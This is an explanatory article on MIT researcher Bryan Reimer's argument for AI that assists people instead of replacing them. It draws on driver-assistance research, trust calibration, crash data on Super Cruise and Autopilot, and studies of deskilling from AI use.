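# Bryan Reimer on AI hype, trust in automation and AI that assists people

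## Bryan Reimer's work and the terms of his argument

Bryan Reimer is a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies what people do when a machine takes over part of a task they used to do. For more than two decades he has mostly studied driving. His field is human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines, and how to design machines accordingly. More recently he has applied what he learned from cars to artificial intelligence more broadly, first in a 2024 keynote and then in the book *How to Make AI Useful* (2025), written with the Swedish futurologist Magnus Lindkvist.

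Reimer works at MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics and its AgeLab research group. He holds a doctorate in industrial and manufacturing engineering from the University of Rhode Island, where he took courses in AI as a doctoral student about 25 years ago. According to the center's *Bryan Reimer, PhD*, he has more than 350 publications. He has also advised the US government. In 2024 the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, appointed him to a committee on new transport technology, where he was vice chair of the AI subcommittee. That year he also joined a Federal Aviation Administration committee on human factors in aviation safety.

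### The two consortia and who pays for them

Much of Reimer's evidence comes from the Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) Consortium, which he founded in 2015 and runs with his MIT colleagues Pnina Gershon and Bruce Mehler. Its researchers fit production cars with recording equipment and let people drive them as they normally would. Lex Fridman, who used to work on the project, lists Teslas, Volvos, Range Rovers and Cadillacs among the cars in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*. The equipment logged each car's position, motion and internal network messages. Some drivers kept it for a month and others for more than a year. By its tenth anniversary, the consortium had collected hundreds of terabytes of recordings, according to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025).

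This method is useful because it catches behaviour that people wouldn't admit to in a questionnaire. Around the time of the book's release, Reimer summed up what he had learned from it in an interview on The AI Movement Podcast, *How an MIT Research Scientist Makes AI Useful*: "people do a lot of what we know they shouldn't do."

His other consortium, Advanced Human Factors Evaluator for Attentional Demand (AHEAD), is two years older and works on a narrower problem, how to measure the demand that a screen, a voice menu or an alert places on a driver. The Japanese parts maker DENSO, the AgeLab and the firm Touchstone Evaluations founded it in 2013. AHEAD's researchers wanted a method that weighs different kinds of demand against one another instead of setting a fixed limit for each, so that a designer could, for example, accept a little more listening in return for less looking. They also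 wanted to talk about managing attention rather than distraction, as MIT AgeLab's *Advanced Human Factors Evaluation for Automotive Demand (AHEAD) Consortium* explains. Managing attention also covers drivers who have too little to do because the car is doing most of the driving.

In November 2025, Reimer gave an everyday example of managed attention on the Automotive Leaders Podcast, a programme for car-industry managers. His children call while he is leaving a busy highway. The car holds the call for a few seconds, tells the children why, and connects them once he is off the exit.

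Industry money supports both consortia. Reimer said in an MIT article (2025) about the university's work with Toyota that more than 25 organisations have invested in AVT since its founding. Toyota was a founding member and still contributes. When the insurer Travelers joined in 2019, the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2019) named other members, including the carmakers Jaguar Land Rover, Volvo and Audi, the insurers Liberty Mutual and Progressive, and Google, Consumer Reports and J.D. Power. An older biography, MIT AgeLab's *Bryan Reimer*, also lists BMW, Honda, Ford, Subaru, Mazda, large parts suppliers such as Aptiv, and the US Department of Transportation as supporters of his research.

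These names matter because Reimer compares carmakers' products in public. On The AI Movement Podcast, he praised General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free driving system, as a design built around the driver. He criticised Tesla's Autopilot as a technology-first system that at the start "kind of left the human completely out of the equation". He said Super Cruise had far fewer incidents but gave no figures. Neither General Motors nor Tesla is on the lists above, so nothing in them indicates that he was praising a sponsor. But the lists are partial and some years old, and several companies on them compete with Tesla.

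His advisory posts raise a subtler question. He sits on the research advisory board of Autoliv, which makes airbags and seat belts, and he used to advise Affectiva, a company that built software to read people's faces, until Smart Eye bought it. Smart Eye sells cameras that monitor drivers. A researcher who thinks cars should watch and support the person at the wheel is good news for a firm of that kind. That doesn't make him wrong, and he evidently held the view on other grounds, but a reader should know about the connection. (Aptiv's chief executive and Affectiva's co-founder both wrote endorsements for the book.)

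### Assisting a driver and doing without one

Engineers classify these systems on a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Witman, Prior and Mackelprang (2026) explain in *A winding road to self-driving cars* that the car needs a driver at Levels 0 to 2. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems.

| Level | Division of labour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives; the car may warn, or brake in an emergency | Automatic emergency braking |
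| 1 | The system steers or controls speed, but does not do both | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver must watch the road and stays responsible | General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | The system drives in set conditions; the person may look away but must take over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The system drives within set places and conditions, with no human ready to take over | Waymo's robotaxis |
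| 5 | The system drives anywhere a person could, with no human backup | None so far |

Super Cruise is a Level 2 system even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, because they must keep watching the road. *The real self-driving revolution remains years away* (MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, 2021) describes Super Cruise's job as relieving the driver of mundane work such as holding a lane. A Waymo robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. The distinction that matters for Reimer's argument is between driver assistance (Level 2), which changes what the driver does, and automated driving (Level 4), which removes the driver from the car. Full autonomy (Level 5) is a further step, and he thinks it is much more distant than its promoters have said.

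Reimer would skip Level 3. People buy such a system so that they can stop paying attention, yet they have to take over when it runs into difficulty. Felts reports in *Bryan Reimer Argues Against "Level 3" Autonomous Vehicles* that he told a trade magazine, "There is no need for level 3." He expected the handoffs to confuse people and wanted the industry to go from Level 2 to Level 4. In a better-known remark, quoted by the journalist Pete Bigelow at AVT's anniversary event, he called Level 3 systems "an engineer's dream and a plaintiff attorney's next yacht".

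The distinction between assistance and replacement also applies to simpler equipment. Reimer said on The AI Movement Podcast that carmakers added the backup camera to help drivers who were also looking over their shoulders, but many drivers have since stopped turning round and now watch only the narrow view on the screen. They use the camera as a substitute for looking around because they overtrust it, which means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies.

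### From a TEDx talk to a book

Reimer first made the case to a general audience in June 2018, at a TEDx event in Waltham, Massachusetts. He argued in *There's more to the safety of driverless cars than artificial intelligence* that automated roads could be very safe, provided that people first planned the systems needed around the cars.

Reimer's columns for Forbes are closer to the news. In one, probably from the spring of 2019, when Transport Topics published *Tesla Gears Up for Driverless Cars in 2020 Amid Skepticism*, he responded to Elon Musk's predictions about driverless vehicles. According to MIT News's summary, Reimer wrote that no fully self-driving system was likely within a few years, and he expected a run of features that keep the driver as a backup. In a column on what he calls collaborative driving, quoted by MIT News, he presented cars that assist their drivers more fully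 as the first of many "stepping-stones" towards driverless ones. He does not oppose automation, and MIT News reports that in another column he wrote that agreed guardrails for testing on public roads might be the most important step to speed up adoption.

Reimer turned to AI in general in the spring of 2024, when AI Sweden, a Swedish centre for applied AI that he advises, challenged him to say something new on the subject. In his keynote, he told organisations to invest in AI that would "support or augment instead of replace human intelligence". AI Sweden's *The latest advancements in decentralized learning* (2024) records that he wanted less emphasis on new methods, over-optimised systems and autonomous decisions, and more on robust systems that use existing methods to support a person's decision.

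That June he met Lindkvist in Lisbon. Over dinner, after "a glass of wine or two or three", Lindkvist asked what he thought about AI, and Reimer answered with the thesis of the keynote. They talked through the summer, began writing in the autumn, and had a manuscript due at the end of March 2025. LID Publishing released the book in Britain that October and in the United States in November. Reimer then explained it in interviews, most fully in the two podcasts already mentioned.

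### Wow, Whoa and Grow

The book has three parts, and Reimer says the sequence fits many technologies besides AI. "Wow" is the stage of amazement at what the technology can do. Here Reimer and Lindkvist give AI three roles. As a doer, it automates chores with fairly clear right answers, like sorting email or suggesting meeting times. As a creator, it produces a poem, a picture or a first draft from scratch. As an assistant, it amplifies a skill that somebody already has, and Reimer sees the most value in this role. The roles overlap in practice, since Reimer thinks a person who gets a first draft from AI should then improve it.

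MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *MIT CTL Scientist and Global Futurologist Launch Book* (2025) describes the "whoa" stage as the discovery of AI's limits and the messy business of making it work at scale. In the November interview, Reimer talked more about the people who slow the technology down. He mentioned a colleague in charge of e-learning at MIT who worries that educators won't let AI change teaching as much as it should, and a campaign in Massachusetts for a ballot measure against automated vehicles. Part of the trouble is that technology can change in months, while people take decades or generations and governments take even longer. Reimer considers some of the resistance sensible, because privacy and security need guardrails. He attributes some of it to fear of the unknown, which can lead to undertrust, the refusal to rely on a system as much as its reliability would justify.

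"Grow" presents a choice between two ways forward, which Reimer compares to filling potholes and paving a road. Filling potholes means fixing the immediate problem, while paving means asking how the whole system should work in the long run, then rebuilding technology, habits and policy together. An AI summary of a meeting is a real but small efficiency, no different from having a note-taker. A tool that turned the discussion into a work plan, with names and days attached, would require the organisation to unlearn how it runs meetings.

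The groundwork still missing for automated cars is largely legal. Reimer told the Automotive Leaders Podcast that the United States has promising local trials of automated driving but no national framework to guide them, so states take their own approaches. He would also like the law to treat carmakers somewhat as it treats drug companies. A drug company has to show from clinical data that a product works, and society accepts that the evidence may later prove incomplete. The process he wants for cars would be quicker than drug approval, and carmakers would correct mistakes through software updates as they learned of them. He had made a similar comparison in Forbes, where he wrote, as quoted by MIT News, that the risks of automation need balancing against its benefits, as with "lifesaving drugs with known side effects".

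### Capable and useful

Reimer's argument rests on a distinction between capability and usefulness. A tool is capable if it can perform some task, but for Reimer it becomes useful only when people harness that capability "to actually do something of value". He said on The AI Movement Podcast that engineers can build a tool with incredible powers, "but if no one touches it, it's not useful to anybody".

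Reimer uses the iPhone as one of his illustrations. The BlackBerry and the iPod had already supplied most of the fundamentals, and the touchscreen made the smartphone useful to so many people by changing how they interacted with it. He thinks companies that announce an "AI strategy" before they know what they want AI for take the opposite approach, starting from the capability and assuming that the use will follow. He would start by observing the intended users.

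By this definition, a tool must be adopted to be useful, but adoption isn't enough. Almost all drivers adopted the backup camera, and some now look around less than they did before. Judging whether a tool is useful therefore requires knowing how people use it after they adopt it. AVT made its recordings to answer this kind of question.

Reimer's central claim is that AI does the most good when it strengthens a person's skill and leaves the decision to that person, which he sums up as "copilot, not autopilot". He thinks the amount of good it does will depend less on how capable the technology becomes than on what people and their institutions let it change.

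## Trusting automation too much or too little

A person who makes the final decision still has to judge how much weight to give the machine's advice. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is at the task. Reimer thinks people rely on automation both too much and too little, and human factors researchers had described both errors decades before ChatGPT.

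### Trust and reliance

In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of Honeywell, which makes aircraft controls, named the two errors "misuse" and "disuse". Misuse is relying too much on automation, and they warned that people who do this monitor the system badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help. They thought false alarms commonly caused disuse, often because designers had ignored how rare the danger was. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real dangers and goes off wrongly in 1% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and people will learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for when managers and designers automate a job without thinking about the people who must work with the result.

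Trust helps to explain why people misuse or neglect a system. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish both from trustworthiness, a property of the system that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks of it.

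Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also consider whether a person's trust changes enough when the system gets better or worse, and whether it attaches to the right part of the system. A driver may be right to trust a car's steering on an open motorway but not at roadworks, so a general opinion of the car isn't much use.

### The camera and the refusers

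Reimer's backup camera example shows why it helps to distinguish attitude from behaviour. He attributes the habit of watching only the screen to overtrust, but he also told The AI Movement Podcast that many drivers have "gotten awful lazy". A driver who believes the camera shows everything needs to learn that it doesn't, but one who knows what it misses and still can't be bothered to turn round needs a design that makes looking easier to do or harder to skip.

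Laziness, as well as trust, could plausibly explain why a driver relies too much on automation. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (2025) describes how Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A recording from inside a car can show that a driver didn't look, but not whether the driver trusted the automation or was avoiding effort.

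Reimer knows people who want nothing to do with AI because it seems too risky or might take their information. He expects them to be "left in the dust", and compares their choice to refusing to use a spell checker. At the other extreme, he sees people who pass on AI text they plainly haven't edited. Reimer takes a middle position, treating a chatbot's answer as "an electronic opinion" that is useful at eleven at night when no colleague is awake, though he trusts his colleagues more.

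Not everyone who refuses to use AI underestimates how well it works. Someone who keeps private documents out of a chatbot may have an accurate idea of how well it answers questions but doubt the company that runs it. Reimer's remedy suits this kind of doubt, because he wants companies to be open about what they do with people's data and why, even if some customers dislike the answer.

He also says that people build trust slowly and lose it quickly, and the research that Lee and See review largely supports this. A system's worst behaviour tends to shape trust the most, and a bad start keeps trust low even after the system improves. Predictability matters as much as the size of a fault. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, which people could learn to work around. Distrust can also sustain itself, because people who stop using a system don't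 see it get better. People who gave up on chatbots in 2023, for example, formed their opinions before the tools changed a great deal.

### An illustration: when to check

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a piece of AI work takes 2 minutes and catches every error, while a missed error wastes 200 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if more than 1% of pieces contain an error, so a calibrated user has to know whether the AI's error rate is above or below 1%.

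| True error rate | Average cost of skipping the check | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Check |
| 1 in 100 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | Either |
| 1 in 200 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | Skip |
| 1 in 500 | 0.4 minutes | 2 minutes | Skip |

Suppose a tool gets 1 task in 50 wrong, each error wastes 200 minutes, and checking a task takes 2 minutes. Checking is worthwhile because errors would otherwise waste an average of 4 minutes a task. But a user who believes the error rate is 1 in 500 expects to lose only 0.4 minutes a task and skips the check. Over 500 tasks, this user saves 1,000 minutes of checking and loses 2,000 minutes to errors.

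Undertrust leads to the opposite mistake, too much checking. If the tool errs once in 500 tasks but the user believes it errs once in 50, the user will spend 1,000 minutes on checks, two per task, to prevent one error that would waste 200. Refusing the tool altogether can waste even more time. If the job takes 15 minutes by hand and one minute with the tool, someone who refuses it spends 12 more minutes per task than someone who uses it and checks everything.

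Now suppose a new model lowers the true error rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200. Skipping the check now loses only 1 minute on average, so it becomes the right choice. The overtrusting user is now right without having learned anything, and the careful user wastes a minute on every task. Users therefore have to adjust their trust to each new model and to the stakes. If a missed error loses 20,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below 1 in 10,000, which is why a driver may need to watch the road even when the car almost never makes a mistake.

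Lee and See accept the same logic, and note that relying on imperfect automation can be sensible even though it will sometimes produce a wrong result. But users rarely know the error rate, and they learn it slowly from experience. If a system makes 1 error in 50 tasks, more than a third of users would see no errors in their first 50. The Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024), the US government committee on which Reimer served, warned that after 99 successes, few people would expect a catastrophic hundredth attempt. Clumsy early systems reminded people that automation could fail, so better technology could make overtrust worse.

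### A culture that reports its failures

The committee recommended that the department run AI "shadows" alongside its normal work, so that officials could compare decisions made by people with decisions left more to AI. Such a trial could let an organisation estimate a tool's error rate before anyone depends on it.

The committee advised the department to prepare for AI, foster a trustworthy culture, realise the benefits and manage the risks. The shadows come under the second of these four headings, where the committee also asked the department to publish its failures with AI as well as its successes, set standards for explaining AI systems, and give all staff a set of generative AI tools so that they could learn the limits for themselves. Its guiding idea was that institutions must keep earning trust rather than assume they have it.

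Reimer and Lindkvist recommend the four headings to companies as well. Jan Griffiths, host of the Automotive Leaders Podcast, suggested that a company won't succeed with AI until it fixes its culture, and Reimer called that "a fair one". He argued that a carmaker can blame a driver for a driver's mistake, but once software makes the decision, investigators can trace it to a choice that developers wrote into the code. He wants companies to stop looking for somebody to blame, and he would let employees experiment freely as long as they report what worked and what failed.

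This argument rests on experience rather than a comparison of companies, and it concerns trust between colleagues, not trust in automation. Colleagues who trust one another completely can still overtrust a chatbot. But people need to hear about a system's failures to judge how far to trust it, and employees who fear blame have a reason to keep quiet about them.

The committee's text is a consensus rather than a statement of Reimer's own views. He told the AgeLab's Niels Wu that people with "seemingly polar opposite perspectives" had lobbied for their positions (*Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee Delivers Report to U.S. Department of Transportation*). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, voted against the AI chapter, partly because she didn't want the department to prejudge the AI in automated vehicles as higher risk. In his own comment on the chapter, Reimer repeated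 his call to weigh risks against benefits and asked for flexible guidance because the best solution may change.

### Is undertrust rare?

Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and college dean, thinks overtrust is a much bigger problem than distrust. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust* (2024), she accepts that people sometimes swing to distrust after a failure, but says this is rare. Her main evidence is a 2011 experiment in which her team staged a fire alarm, with smoke in the hallways, and had a robot guide people away from the exit. People repeatedly followed the robot even though they could see the exit signs and it had already led some of them to a wrong room.

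The result is striking, but people have little time to think during an alarm and may reasonably assume a robot guide is part of the building's emergency plan. Howard also points out that nobody demands a ban on flying after a plane crash, but a person can undertrust aeroplanes and drive instead without wanting to ban them.

Professionals making judgements in their own field can instead trust AI too little. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring of Purdue University about two experiments he ran with colleagues. In one, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it when its estimate was 95%. Moehring attributes most of this to overconfidence, with the fact-checkers acting as if their own information were much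 better than it was.

The other experiment gave more than 225 radiologists a tool trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. The tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them, so most would have done better by following it. But on average, using it didn't improve their accuracy. They moved towards its assessment, but not in the right way. Its confident predictions made them more accurate, especially when it predicted that a case was negative, but its uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

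Moehring compares the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who starts from their own estimate and adjusts it exactly as far as the new evidence warrants. The radiologists gave the tool's reading too little weight overall. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although they and the tool had looked at the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the tool both notice the same shadow on a lung, that is largely one piece of evidence, but the radiologists tended to count it twice.

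Howard's claim is therefore too general, and Reimer is right to worry about both errors. But unlike the refusers Reimer describes, the people in these experiments used the tool and misjudged how much weight to give its advice. Both experiments also tested AI that classifies cases. Moehring says researchers lack an equally natural benchmark for generative AI, which makes it harder to tell whether chatbot users rely on it too much. Communications of the ACM reports that experienced users can distrust AI too much, but also that people and AI often do worse together, mostly because people fail to overrule its wrong suggestions.

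### Does transparency improve calibration?

Reimer says that "trust is best built to me with transparency", but Lee and See tell designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. Whether transparency helps with that depends on what a system reveals.

Explanations have a poor record of helping people judge when to trust AI. Researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft found in 2021 that they could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who discusses the problem in Communications of the ACM, thinks explanations often give people a feeling of understanding without making them think. Vivid detail can have a similar effect. In one study that Lee and See review, pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

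Telling people plainly how reliable a tool is has worked better. Pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was sometimes wrong divided their attention more sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. But this information isn't enough by itself, since Moehring's fact-checkers saw the AI's confidence in every case and still misjudged how much to rely on it.

The committee's advice on wording shows how easily the two aims can diverge. It told the department to avoid the word "monitoring" where it would cause confusion or fear, or where the privacy risk was minimal, and it preferred "driver safety support systems" to "driver monitoring". Carol Flannagan, a committee member from the University of Michigan, suggested using the word whenever anyone considers a system to be monitoring, and focusing on how people use it. If the goal is calibrated trust, she has the better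 argument. A gentler name may make drivers more comfortable with a camera in the car, but they learn nothing from it about how well the camera works or where the images go.

Another member, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, wanted many policy discussions to focus less on whether people trust a technology and more on whether the organisations in charge of it are trustworthy. That would shift some of the burden from users, who often judge badly, to companies. Users' trust would still matter. Lee and See argue that people fall back on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, so designers will inevitably influence that trust. They suggest that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if people can tell when to rely on it.

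Designers can also make people stop and think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this on 200 people recruited online, using obstacles such as a checklist or a timer that prevented a quick answer. When the researchers had a simulated AI give wrong suggestions, people did better with these obstacles than with explanations. But people disliked the obstacles, and those who benefited most were already inclined to think hard. Howard would go further and have an AI reduce its service when a user ignores its warnings about its limits.

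Handing the task back to the person for a while may be less irritating. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants did several tasks at once while automation monitored the engines. Those who had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed.

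## Driver assistance as a model for using generative AI

Handing a job back to the person for ten minutes helps because watching a machine can be harder than doing the work. Reimer knows the problem from cars and expects to see it with chatbots too. On the Automotive Leaders Podcast, he called AI "automation by a different language". His argument amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation changes a person's task instead of removing it.
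2. A person who only supervises loses attention and, over time, skill.
3. The machine hands over when it reaches its limits, which is when the person is least ready.
4. Office work with a chatbot has the same structure.

Therefore, people should build and use AI to assist: as a copilot, not an autopilot.

### An argument from 1983

The argument up to the step to office work goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the people who run industrial plants. She observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". One of these is checking that the automation works, and people are bad at it. Even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because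 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has been monitoring instead of operating may be a beginner again. By the time the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the work requires more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training.

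Reimer made the same point about cars in MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *The biggest myth about self-driving cars* (2020): "the more you automate, the more you need to educate". He said that drivers learn by driving, so those who do less of the driving will be more like novices. His recordings also showed that supervising a car takes attention. In his March 2020 talk *What Do Production ADAS and ADS Systems Tell Us About the Migration*, he reported that adaptive cruise control increased the attention drivers gave to the instrument panel by more than 50%, and that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also steers, increased it by almost 200%.

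### Super Cruise and Autopilot

Reimer's main examples of good and bad design are Super Cruise and Autopilot, both Level 2 systems. In the 2020 talk he said Super Cruise's automation might be the stronger, but he was more impressed by how it managed the driver. A camera checks that the driver looks at the road every six seconds. A light on the steering wheel is green while the car steers, blue while the driver overrides it and red when the driver must take over. Drivers who don't pay attention lose access to the system. He thought Autopilot's drivers struggled because people can't stay attentive while deciding from moment to moment whether to drive or monitor.

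Reimer said in the same talk that Chuck Green, the lead researcher on Super Cruise, had retired from General Motors and was working part-time with Reimer's group. This ties the group more closely to one side of the comparison than anything in the consortia's membership lists does.

An outside assessment partly supports him. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated the safeguards of 14 such systems in cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years, and only one was rated above marginal.

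| Safeguard | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Marginal | Poor |
| Driver monitoring | Poor | Poor |
| Attention reminders | Good | Poor |
| Emergency procedures | Good | Acceptable |
| Lane changes | Poor | Good |
| Resuming cruise control after a stop | Acceptable | Poor |
| Shared steering | Poor | Poor |
| Keeping other safety features on | Good | Poor |

Super Cruise was better at reminding drivers to pay attention and at dealing with those who didn't. But both systems stop centring the car in its lane when the driver steers, while Ford's and Nissan's keep helping. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of a car passing a pickup truck that was crowding their lane. Owners of cars that share steering in this way were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would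 keep their hands off the wheel. People may act differently on the road, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. Still, there is a good case that Ford's and Nissan's systems are more collaborative.

### Did Super Cruise crash less?

Reimer's claim that Super Cruise had "far fewer incidents" is true of the number of crashes. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) analyses crashes that carmakers reported to the US road safety regulator in which driver assistance was in use shortly before impact. Tesla accounts for 3,763 of them, about 85%.

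The count can't show which system is safer. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's guide to the data, says carmakers don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them. A company whose cars transmit crash data may also report more crashes than one that waits to hear from customers. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its hands-free system two weeks later from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

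GM (2026) says its customers had driven a billion hands-free miles by April, but Electrek notes that Tesla publishes no mileage that outsiders can audit. Tesla also withholds the software version, so outsiders can't tell Autopilot's crashes from those of its more ambitious Full Self-Driving system. Even good mileage figures wouldn't be enough to compare the companies' safety, because GM's Super Cruise works only on mapped roads, mostly highways, where crashes are relatively rare.

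A fairer test compares cars with and without Super Cruise on the same roads. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, did this with police reports from 12 states and found no evidence of a difference in crash risk. General Motors paid for the study and employed three of its five authors. (Another was Carol Flannagan, who later served with Reimer on the transport committee.)

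The researchers had only eight relevant crashes of Super Cruise cars on suitable roads, and the system had been on around the time of just one. Owners used it for about 18% of their driving on such roads, so if it made no difference to crash risk, it would likely have been on for one or two of the eight. Even zero crashes with it on would have come up by chance about one time in five.

The study's choice of comparison cars matters for Reimer's argument because both groups had automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping help and blind-spot alerts, which earlier research had found to reduce crashes. These features monitor while a person drives. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that Super Cruise or Autopilot, which drive while a person supervises, prevent crashes. Reimer's word "copilot" covers both arrangements, but the safety evidence is much better for features that monitor while a person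 drives.

### Collaborative driving and an electronic editor

Reimer calls his wider approach collaborative driving, and in Forbes he asked for more work on it. In the 2020 talk he described the relationship between car and driver as "mutual support", in which the car detects whether the driver is paying attention and the driver knows what the car can handle. He cited the aviation industry, which concluded that it should combine automation with pilots' skill instead of replacing pilots.

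In many of his examples, the person does more than supervise. For example, a car that is low on fuel might find one station that is 10 cents cheaper but three minutes away and another that is 5 cents cheaper and one minute away. The driver decides how much time the saving is worth.

Reimer uses ChatGPT in a similar way. He told The AI Movement Podcast that he writes what he wants to say, tells ChatGPT who the audience is, and asks it to suggest changes to the wording, tone and flow. His colleagues then receive a more finished text. He uses it for ideas only occasionally. He also asks it to interpret confusing messages from other people, since he gets more bad writing from humans than from machines.

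When Reimer uses ChatGPT as an editor, it checks his work, much like a blind-spot alert checks a driver's. Someone who asks a chatbot for a whole report and then skims it is like a driver using Super Cruise, overseeing a machine that does the work. Elsewhere, Reimer advises people to let AI fill the blank page and then improve on the result, which is closer to Super Cruise than his own use of ChatGPT is.

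### Where office work differs from driving

A driver may have seconds to react, but someone reading a draft can often return to it the next day, and can look up the source or ask a colleague if something seems odd. Bainbridge thought time pressure mattered a great deal, writing that people without it "can be impressive problem solvers". When somebody reviews work before it takes effect, the problem of a sudden handover largely disappears, and the analogy with driver assistance is much weaker.

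The comparison with driver assistance is stronger for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions, such as changing files or sending messages, while a person monitors them. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to this arrangement. An agent can finish many steps before its supervisor notices a mistake, which makes the supervisor's job more like a plant operator's than an editor's.

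Chatbots' errors can also be harder to see. A driver can see a car drift over a lane marking, but an invented reference may look just like a real one. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because when automation hides the early signs of trouble, the operator may discover it too late. A chatbot may reach its limits and carry on without handing the task back to the user. The user has to know enough to notice, which strengthens Reimer's case for keeping a skilled person involved.

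Cars can monitor their drivers' eyes, but a chatbot usually can't detect whether a user has read its draft before sending it on. In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *I'm not drunk, it's my car* (2020), Reimer said that people aren't equipped to oversee automation without support. Office workers get less of that support than Super Cruise drivers. An employer could plant errors in AI drafts to keep reviewers alert, but Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a system's failures would make operators distrust it.

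The comparison with driving therefore works best when one person quickly approves a lot of machine work, and worst when someone has time to check a single important document. It supports Reimer's worry about inattention in offices, but his favourite remedy doesn't apply there.

### What people lose when AI helps

Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

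That is a large fall, but the cause is uncertain. The study was observational, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period. Doctors who used AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without AI, even though AI is supposed to raise the rate. Either the doctors' skill fell by more than the AI could make up, or something else changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

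In a much-publicised MIT study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote from their own essays, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Bainbridge had wondered whether control-room operators might similarly fail to remember information that a display had made too easy to take in.

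In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stankovic, Hirche and colleagues criticised the original study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. Only 18 people returned for the study's last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. Forgetting an essay also doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to write one. The study is better evidence that people engaged less with the task than that they lost a skill.

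Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. AI users who asked for explanations did better than those who mainly had the assistant write the code. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger learners may have been the ones who asked questions, but the pattern fits Reimer's advice. It also fits Bainbridge's fear that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual work, which later generations of operators wouldn't have.

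Reimer accepts that skills will decline. If AI does all your editing, he told The AI Movement Podcast, "you're not gonna be such a good editor anymore". He thinks children may learn differently from their parents, and that society should choose which skills it wants people to have instead of trying to preserve all the old ones. This is sensible, but his own conclusion limits which skills people can give up. Anyone who has to improve an AI's draft needs to be a good editor, and Reimer mostly uses ChatGPT for editing.

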